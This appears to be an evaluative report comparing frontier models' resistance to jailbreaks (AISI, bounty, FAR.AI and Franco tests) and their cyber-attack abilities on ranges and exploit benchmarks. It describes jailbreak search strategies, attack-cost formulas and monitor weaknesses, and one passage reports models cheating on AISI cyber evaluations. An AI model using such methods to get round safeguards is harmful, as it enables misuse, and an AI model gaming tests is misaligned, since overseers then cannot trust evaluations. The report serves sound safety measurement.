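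The system cards for Astra and Fable 5.1 list no safeguard test by AISI. AISI's list of red-team research, which runs to 23 November 2026, includes a study of unauthorised attacks by Astra in simulations, but no title on how long Astra's safeguards took to break. It also has no such title for Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which both came out that month or shortly before. The developers published AISI's findings on GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 in their own system cards, so the series of published results stops if a developer leaves such a test out or AISI doesn't run one.

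### What bounty hunters found

A bounty programme pays people for the jailbreaks they find, so it can draw on far more people than one institute employs. Anthropic runs one with Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems. The programme includes a public competition to jailbreak Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, and a private one to jailbreak Fable 5.

By 5 June 2026 the public competition had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took on the order of 1,000 hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. Two attacks each succeeded on a single task, and both were simpler tasks with legitimate as well as harmful uses. None of the 2,000 submissions to the private competition worked. Anthropic considered that competition so difficult that it began paying participants by the hour to keep them interested. It doesn't report how many people took part in either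 competition or how much they earned.

These results look much better than AISI's, but the participants had a harder job than a real attacker would. They couldn't use the programming interface, which would have let them run highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic's own automated attacker could go back, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks.

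A thousand hours spread over many people also differs from a thousand hours by one team. The public figures average one attempt every 36 seconds, so many attempts were probably quick variations on the same idea. AISI's testers work on safeguards full time and can build on what they learned from the last model. Large public tests can still find serious weaknesses, as Anthropic's did in February 2025.

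### Which results are comparable

The table lists published results from AISI, Davies, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with AISI's test of GPT-5.5. The first two rows give the models' release dates, and the other rows give the date of the test or of the publication that reports it.

| Date | Model | Domain | Tester | Time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | Unnamed model A | Biology | AISI | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a known attack |
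| Six months later | Unnamed model B | Biology | AISI | More than 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| About 2025 | Models from different companies | Biology in AISI's version | AISI | About 30 minutes to 5 hours | Jailbreaks |
| About 2025 | One unnamed model | Biology; other harms | AISI | About 5 hours; about 10 minutes | Jailbreaks |
| First half of 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Cyber | AISI | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak; fix not verified |
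| June 2026 | Fable 5 | Cyber | AISI | A few hours; about 2 more days | Single answers; some multi-step tasks |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards | Cyber | Public bounty | About 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| June 2026 | Opus 4.8 with Fable-like safeguards | Cyber | Trajectory Labs | 5 days to adapt an attack | One difficult task and several simpler ones |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Cyber | AISI | Often within hours | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
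| September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Cyber | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Mainly cyber | Four private organisations | Not reported | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The first two rows can be compared with each other, as can the two times within each of the next two rows, because the same institute used roughly the same measure in each case. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 share a developer, a domain and a tester, but "often within hours" is too vague to show whether the time went up or down. It makes a rise as large as the 40-fold jump very unlikely, though.

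The most hopeful comparison is between a model in Davies's talk, which took about 10 minutes to jailbreak outside biology, and GPT-5.5, which took six hours in cybersecurity. This is weak evidence that companies have extended serious protection beyond biology, because Davies doesn't say which other harms his team tested or whose model it was.

The rows for the bounty and the private companies aren't comparable with AISI's because the testers had different skills, access and tasks.

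### Why an hour of expert time isn't a fixed unit

Measuring how long safeguards last requires agreement on what counts as a jailbreak, and people disagree about that. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with prompts alone soon after its launch. Anthropic replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak, so by its definition the safeguards hadn't failed.

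The 74-hour test of Fable 5.1 raises the same problem. In four sessions, the testers ended up with a working exploit for a publicly documented flaw. Fable 5.1 had answered only requests that its rules allow, and a weaker model supplied the critical steps for turning its answers into an attack. Anthropic doesn't count this as a universal jailbreak, which is fair, since each approach worked only on its own task. It also expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1, in which case the attacker gained little from it. If Anthropic is wrong about that, Fable 5.1 provided real help while its safeguards worked as designed, and measuring only the time to a universal jailbreak would miss that help.

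The testers also improve. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says his team has developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders have made progress. Suppose last year's model took six hours to break and this year's also takes six. The safeguards may still have become much stronger, because this year's testers are better. But real attackers can learn too, and for them the job would be no harder than before.

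Automation makes the hours even harder to interpret. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a computer does most of the searching, the expert's hours can fall while the total effort, including computing power, stays the same or rises. The attacker then needs less patience but perhaps more money. The technique doesn't guarantee success. Trajectory Labs spent roughly five days applying it to the Fable-like safeguards and got some single answers but no universal jailbreak.

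Outside testers often know things that a criminal wouldn't. When AISI tested biology safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025, OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards, models with some of their guardrails removed, and internal policy guidance. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the exact wording of the rules and the reasoning of the monitoring model, and could see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. OpenAI gives testers this access because it helps them find faults quickly, but it also makes the safeguards look easier to break than they would be for a criminal.

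OpenAI also switched off some enforcement measures during the 2025 tests, so the expert hours were measured without the risk of a ban, which is one of the main ways safeguards are supposed to slow people down. None of the published results compares the same team with and without special access, so there is no way to correct the times for that access.

Short tests can create the opposite error and make a model look stronger than it is. A test that ends without a jailbreak shows only that the testers needed more time than they had. If a team finds universal jailbreaks at an average rate of one every 25 hours, it still has about a 5% chance of finding none in 74 hours. By the same calculation, the public bounty cannot rule out an average of about one every 330 hours. Both figures assume a constant rate of discovery, which is generous to the testers if they have already tried their best ideas.

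Anthropic's draft severity scale is partly an attempt to describe a jailbreak more fully than the time spent finding it can. Anthropic and its partners propose to rate the effort needed to obtain and use a technique, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, and how many different tasks it works on. The scale would distinguish a trivial trick from an attack that unlocks everything, even if both took a week to find. Time is a cruder measure, but an outsider can record it, whereas the ratings depend on judgement and so far a developer has been applying them to its own models.

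Expert time is a poor guide to how long a novice would need. The first model in AISI's comparison was broken with a public attack, so a novice who knew where to find it could probably have broken the model almost as quickly as the expert did. Breaking the second model required inventing a new attack, which most novices couldn't do. For them, the improvement between the two models may have been much larger than 40-fold, but only until someone published a working attack.

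## Standardised attack tests across companies

Expert times are hard to compare because the testers, their access and their tasks differ between models. A standardised test uses the same attacks and the same harmful requests on every model, making weaker safeguards easier to identify. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published such a test in July 2026. The test found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two leading models and none in two others.

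### FAR.AI's leaderboard

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published research, code repositories and online forums. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500 that seemed likely to work.

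The targets were 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half of them ask for specific technical information that has little legitimate use whatever the user's reasons. The other half state a harmful purpose openly. Trying every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers filtered the combinations in three stages, separately for each model and domain:

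1. A combination first faced eight requests, and went on if it worked on at least four.
2. It then faced 24 new requests, and again had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. A combination that worked on at least 75% of them counted as a universal jailbreak.

Passing in one domain was enough, so a "universal" jailbreak here may work only for, say, explosives.

| Model | Random combinations that passed (of 1,000) | Expert combinations that passed (of 500) | Average cost of finding one at random |
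|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at more than $14,000 |

Some experience with jailbreaks helped a great deal. The red-teamer's combinations passed 12 times as often as random ones on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. Both sets mostly exploited the same weak points, though, since they did well in the same domains. Neither produced a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models.

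Grok sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers asked each question ten times, it did so at least once for 15 of the 180 technical requests. The other three models together did so for two.

The researchers also recorded how often a company's systems rejected a plain request before the model began to answer. Google's systems rejected nearly all biology requests this way but no cybersecurity requests, and SpaceXAI's showed a similar contrast. Biology was also the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak for either company's model. These results fit AISI's observation that some companies have built extra protection only for biology.

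Anthropic's systems correctly rejected all 360 requests across the five domains. But the test included no harmless requests, so a system that blocked every question about chemistry would also have scored perfectly. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a newer index in December that avoids this problem by combining the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of similar harmless ones it answers. The index covers 56 models and includes a test of refusals under common attacks.

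### What the dollar figures mean

The $58 and $278 are simple averages, in which the researchers divided what they spent on a model by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. This implies that they spent about $3,700 on the random search against Grok and $5,000 on the one against Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, however, and has to make sure that it is reliable. An appendix therefore estimates the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that works:

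cost = price per request × requests per combination × combinations tried × correction for near-duplicates

The attacker first screens each combination on eight requests. If it works on at least half, the attacker tests it on 103 requests in total. This sample size gives an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, with at most a 5% chance of accepting one that works only 75% of the time. The last term raises the estimate when the successful combinations are mostly variations on one idea, because the model then has fewer separate weaknesses than there are successful combinations.

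As a hypothetical example, if a request costs 10 cents and a fifth of combinations pass the screen, the attacker makes 8 + 0.2 × 95 = 27 requests per combination on average. If one combination in 50 is universal and the correction factor is 2, the expected cost is $0.10 × 27 × 50 × 2 = $270.

The researchers also estimated the cost for an attacker who skips the screen and gives every combination the full test.

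| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Biological | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, every entry would be ">$14,200". This is a lower bound, because none of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded and the formula would therefore give an infinite expected number of tries. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal, the chance that 1,000 random ones would all fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The researchers can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one combination in 333 works, and that an attacker would have to try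 at least 333 on average, at a cost of $14,200. The true average cost could be much higher, or infinite if no combination works, but a lucky attacker could still succeed on the first try.

Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 bound with and without screening, but by their own formula, an attacker who drops nearly every combination after eight requests makes about a thirteenth as many requests as one who always makes 103. If $14,200 is right without screening, the bound with screening should be nearer $1,100. The bound is also the same for every company, although their prices differ.

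FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold. That figure compares the $58 average with the $14,200 bound, which were calculated differently. The fairer comparison is between attackers who don't screen. For them, breaking Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol costs at least 15 times as much as breaking Grok does outside biology. The real gap may be far larger, but this experiment can't establish that. The announcement also says the $58 attack worked in every domain, but the technical report requires an attack to work in only one, and random search found no successful attack on Grok in biology.

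These figures are not market prices, because they leave out the cost of obtaining FAR.AI's software and of replacing an account that the model's developer bans partway through the search. They are more useful for ranking models. The order stayed the same whenever the researchers changed the settings of the calculation, with Grok always the cheapest to break and Gemini next.

### The grader's mistakes and the change in Grok

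A small language model graded the answers because there were hundreds of thousands, too many for people to read. It counted an answer as a success only if the answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful information listed for that request. To check the grader, FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the grader had counted 2.3% of unsuccessful answers as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, including a third of those in biology.

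The grader's misses make the 75% threshold much stricter than it looks. If they were spread evenly across attacks, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%, and in biology even a perfect attack would score only 67% and fail. The misses evidently aren't spread evenly, because 385 expert combinations passed on Grok 4.5. But the test probably left out many attacks that worked on most requests. Finding no biology jailbreaks in Grok and Gemini is also weaker evidence than finding no cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5, since the grader missed only 11.4% of successes in cybersecurity.

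The grader's errors are unlikely to explain the gap between companies. The staff's sample included 200 randomly chosen answers from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, an older Anthropic model, and none of the 200 was a successful jailbreak. The researchers didn't check whether harmful answers were accurate, so the results measure how often a model complied, not how useful its answers would have been.

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.3 at the end of June and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3, but none of those ten worked well enough on Grok 4.5 to qualify as universal. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more, and random search found more overall. An attacker seeking help with explosives or hacking would therefore have found Grok 4.5 no harder to break. SpaceXAI may have strengthened only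 its biology safeguards, although the test can't show what the company changed.

### When a newer version is easier to break

Anthropic's models also became easier to break in some ways between versions. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together and added Fable 5.1 some months later. Its 7,826 harmful requests covered a much wider range of subjects than FAR.AI's, including fraud, hate speech, misinformation and copyright as well as cybersecurity.

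An AI model with its refusals removed attacked all three targets in two ways. In the search attack, it tried several prompts, read the answers and refined the most promising prompts. In the persuasion attack, it reworded each request once to make it sound reasonable, without seeing how the target responded. Five models from different companies then judged the apparent successes, and Franco counted only those that at least four considered harmful.

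| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate, persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate, both attacks | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
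| Both attacks, cybersecurity requests only | 9.24% | 0.28% | 1.17% |

Fable 5 was about twice as robust as Opus 4.8, but Fable 5.1 did worse than either, partly because it answers more often. Fable 5 gave no answer to almost half of the attempts, and a blocked request can't produce a harmful answer. Among attempts that got an answer, the search attack worked about equally well on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and only a little better on Fable 5.1. But persuasion worked nearly 14 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5, even when both models answered.

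Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, which weakens the comparison because that model may have been more persuasive. A better attacker should have made Fable 5.1 look worse on every measure, but the search attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the change more than its size. He hasn't run the newer attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question. The ranking of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also depends on how many judges have to agree. Opus 4.8 does worse if one or two are enough, but Fable 5 came out best under every rule.

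The decline mattered less for cyberattacks than the overall rate suggests. Fable 5.1 gave 17 confirmed harmful answers to cybersecurity requests and Fable 5 gave four, out of roughly 1,450 attempts each. Both did far better than Opus 4.8, and neither helped with exploit development. Fable 5.1's worst results were in areas such as psychological manipulation and white-collar crime. A company focused on preventing catastrophic misuse may accept some of these failures, but a single robustness score would not show how results differ between types of misuse.

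OpenAI had a similar setback in biology, which outside testers caught before release. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested an early version of the model with its biology classifiers switched off. This version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, though GPT-6 Astra had refused them under the same conditions. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all. Versions with the full safeguards had refused them throughout, so in this case the other safeguards made up for the model's weaker refusals.

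Results can also change after a model's release. In *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), SecureBio reported repeated runs of its 542 biology prompts. Most models' scores were stable between early October and early November, but the share of benign prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. A leaderboard score from July may therefore be out of date by November even if the model's name hasn't changed.

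### Does greater capability make a model more robust?

A more capable model might be better at both recognising a disguised request and following the disguised instructions. AISI found that capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The finding comes from a straight line fitted to models' scores on GPQA, a science benchmark, and the success rates of attacks from a Gray Swan competition. Knowing a model's GPQA score would therefore reduce the typical error in a guess at its robustness by only about 5%.

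The competition paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports a slight tendency for more capable models to resist attacks better, with many exceptions. For example, GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o and scored better on capability benchmarks, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack.

AISI's analysis covers models released by late 2025. Newer data support the same conclusion, but less directly. In August 2026, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for both capability and resistance to common attacks, while Grok 4.5 entered at the bottom for security. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* put Grok 4.7 third for security. Its six highest-ranked models had security scores between 92 and 98 out of 100, but their capability scores ranged from 18% to 51%. Because F5 selected these six for high security, their scores can't establish whether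 capability and security are related across all models. They show that a model with fairly low capability can score well against common attacks, and Grok's rise suggests that a company can improve its results within months.

Studies of related problems disagree about whether more capable models are easier or harder to attack. *RedPhys* (2026), which tested models that interpret the physical world, found that more accurate models were less vulnerable on average, though larger models remained open to attack. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harms* (2025) found that attacks succeeded more often against agents that performed better, possibly because a competent agent can complete the harmful task, while a weaker one fails and so looks safe.

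A model's capability can also weaken safeguards outside it. AISI points out that a strong model may understand a message that the weaker model monitoring it cannot. The stronger model can then answer a request that the monitor fails to recognise as harmful. Companies that upgrade a model therefore need to upgrade its monitor too.

The evidence so far gives no reason to expect safeguards to improve automatically as models become more capable. It also doesn't rule out a link between robustness and a company's overall resources. Anthropic and OpenAI make some of the most capable models and have spent more than a year building layered safeguards, so comparing a few flagship models could easily make capability look like the cause of robustness.

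### Why fixed attacks miss what adaptive attackers find

In July, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol. The same month, OpenAI reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours. FAR.AI's researchers wrote their attacks before the test and didn't change them in response to the model's answers, although some attacks included a scripted second message. AISI's testers could study each failure and try something else, and they also had inside information about the safeguards.

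Feedback can greatly reduce the number of tries an attacker needs. As a simplified example, suppose a working attack requires the right choice on ten features, each with four options. There are about a million combinations, so 1,000 random tries have only a 0.1% chance of including the right one. If the attacker can tell whether each individual change helped, 40 tries are enough to find all ten choices. Real safeguards reveal less than this, and developers can make the search harder by saying little about why they blocked a request and by banning accounts that keep trying.

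The fixed test covered very little, even within FAR.AI's own set of techniques. Its statistical limit of 0.3% would allow about 300,000 working combinations among 100 million. That many are unlikely, given that all 500 expert combinations failed and that the expert's choices did so much better on Grok and Gemini. But the test did not measure attacks built from techniques outside the set. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks because searching separately against each model would have cost too much, though it acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the best-defended models. It calls its leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", and its chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

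Franco's study tested both kinds of attack on the same models. Fixed disguises, such as encoding a request or splitting it up, succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The search attack succeeded on 8.52% of requests to Opus 4.8 and 5.02% to Fable 5. Learning from refusals doesn't account for all of that difference, because about half of the search attack's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. An attacking model also writes a new prompt for each request, which a fixed template can't do.

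These successes are consistent with FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5. Franco counted an attack as successful if it got one harmful answer, while FAR.AI required the same method to work on at least 75% of the requests in a domain. A long project needs an attack that comes closer to meeting FAR.AI's standard.

Continuing a conversation can also change the result. Cisco attacked 15 closed models with single messages and with longer exchanges. Single messages had similar success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but longer exchanges succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% against GPT-5.4. Three Amazon models, however, resisted longer exchanges better than single messages.

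Fixed tests are still useful. They are easy to repeat on every new model, their results don't depend on the testers' skill or motivation, and many would-be attackers only copy known methods. A model that fails one is open to attacks its developer could have blocked, since other companies already do. But developers can train against the published techniques, and if they do, scores will rise faster than resistance to new attacks.

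Public competitions offer a compromise, because many people attack the same models and can adapt their attacks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in a November 2026 contest. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against the easiest model to break. About three-quarters of the participants never succeeded. However, at a success rate of 0.3%, someone who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

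Attackers might run out of ideas before then, but an earlier competition showed little sign of this. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), successful attacks on every model kept increasing roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. That contest tested instructions hidden in material an agent reads, not users' own harmful requests, and a few skilled participants contributed many of the successes. If misuse attempts follow the same pattern, a low success rate per attempt gives little protection unless the developer also limits the number of attempts.

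## Tests of what the models can do for an attacker

How useful a jailbreak is to an attacker depends on what the model can do without its safeguards. Evaluators therefore often test models with the safeguards switched off or relaxed, so that refusals don't hide the model's ability. In cybersecurity, scores rose so quickly in 2026 that several tests became too easy for the leading models. Biology scores were already high and rose less.

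### Cyber time horizons

A time horizon describes a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert. AISI uses a set of self-contained hacking tasks, such as working out what a compiled program does or exploiting a flaw in a website. It timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then runs a model on the whole set and measures how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.

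A model that solves 80% of 16-minute tasks and half of hour-long ones has a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability and one hour at 50%. The usual definition uses 50%, but AISI's main series uses the stricter 80%. By that measure, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The figure is only a rough guide to any particular task, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly, and they easily finish others that people find hard.

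In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. Starting from 16 minutes:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 45 minutes | About 2 hours |
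| 4.7 months | 5.9 times | 94 minutes | About 9 hours |

The estimate may have changed partly because it covers a different period. The eight-month figure in AISI's trends report drew on models going back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when models trained to reason at length first appeared. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out, and AISI calculates a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from software tasks used by the nonprofit METR.

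Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. If a model's success rate never falls to 80% within the test, its horizon depends on a guess about how it would do on longer tasks.

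They did this under a tight limit of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per task. AISI keeps the limit so it can compare new models with old ones, but says the limit understates what the models can do. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

Cheating could instead inflate the scores. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models that it examined took shortcuts or broke the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A model that gets the answer through a loophole in the test may lack the skill that the task was meant to measure. An attacker could use some shortcuts, but not those that depend on a quirk of the test environment.

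### Cyber ranges

Evaluators use simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Short tasks don't show this, because a whole attack requires the model to plan, combine many steps and recover from mistakes. AISI's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small company network, and Cooling Tower. Both start after the attacker has gained initial access.

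In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed that range in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to say which model was better, since the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from 31% to 83% for the newer Mythos Preview and from 11% to 60% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also averaged a 71.4% success rate on AISI's expert-level single tasks, according to the news site The Decoder.

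An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a high success rate. At 30% per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. But in a real network a failed attempt may alert someone. AISI acknowledges that these ranges had no active defenders, no defensive tools and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

The designers of both ranges had also planted a weak route for the models to find. AISI's next major test, a range called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. It simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive research. AISI gave each model only a machine connected to the network, with no login details, and the goal of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the company's research division.

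AISI reported on 1 December that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The times and costs below come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the numbers of runs come from Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost per success |
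|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this range. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so its models went from failing every attempt to solving every completed run in about two months. The improvement may have been less abrupt than this, because AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, took just over a third as long as GPT-6 Astra.

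AISI was also struck that the models got in by forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them and building their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy range and expected it to stay difficult for some time.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had helped review the range's design, responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The headline refers to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

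Several features of the test made the attack easier than it should have been. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The results are much better evidence that the models can take over a network from the inside than that they can get into one. AISI plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version. AISI had also turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

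Zero Energy ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching. The test therefore can't show whether either model could have stayed undetected for 15 or 42 hours, which is a long time to be active in a network that people monitor. The network was also small, with no cloud services and no real users, so an attacker had fewer ways in than at most companies but also less to search.

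AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or an experienced human guiding the model could improve them. It ran the tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards disabled, so the results show what an attacker could do after bypassing them completely, not what an ordinary user can do.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attack on well-protected software usually involves finding a flaw and then writing an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to take control. Models can improve at one without improving equally at the other.

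A model that gets much better only at exploiting flaws can still do a lot of harm. When a software maker publishes a patch, it also reveals to attackers that there was a flaw. Anyone who hasn't installed the patch is safe only until somebody writes a working exploit, and a model that can write one quickly shortens that time.

OpenAI first tested whether GPT-6 Astra could exploit known flaws. ExploitBench gives a model 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the code that fixed each one. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting tested. OpenAI suspects this score is too high, because some of the flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different published flaw from memory instead.

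OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 39.0% on it. The drop from 100% may overstate the effect of memory, because the scoring seems to differ. The original test gives credit for partial progress and combines five attempts, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of full code execution. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new flaws, and during the test it found and used two zero-days, flaws the software's makers didn't yet know about.

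ExploitGym, which contains 869 known flaws, is scored more strictly. It gives no credit for partial progress and uses an AI judge to check that the exploit relied on the intended flaw. Android Central reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* that Astra scored 42.4%.

The best outside evidence on finding flaws comes from the security company Irregular. Its FrontierCyber test gives models goals to achieve against real, current software and hardware, with no planted flaws. Some challenges require a model to discover a new flaw, while others can be solved with a known one. The table shows results from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and from two of OpenAI's own tests.

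| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Multi-stage attacks, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion tasks, average success | 51% | 52% |
| Reverse engineering (OpenAI), solved within four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
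| Breaking through protective software layers (OpenAI) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |

Astra found several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, including one that let it run its own code on a widely used database server. Irregular also estimated that each success cost about a third as much as with GPT-5.6 Sol. The new zero-days are good evidence that Astra is better than its predecessor at finding flaws as well as exploiting them. But neither Irregular nor OpenAI reports whether skilled people with ordinary tools would have found the same flaws in the same time, so the practical gain to an attacker is still uncertain.

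The models hardly improved at evading detection. An intruder needs this skill most when defenders are watching, and AISI's ranges had no human defenders, so large gains on those ranges may overstate how much better the models have become at attacking an organisation with a good security team.

### Why OpenAI rated Astra "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working exploits in many well-protected critical systems. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could no longer rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the rating on 1 September.

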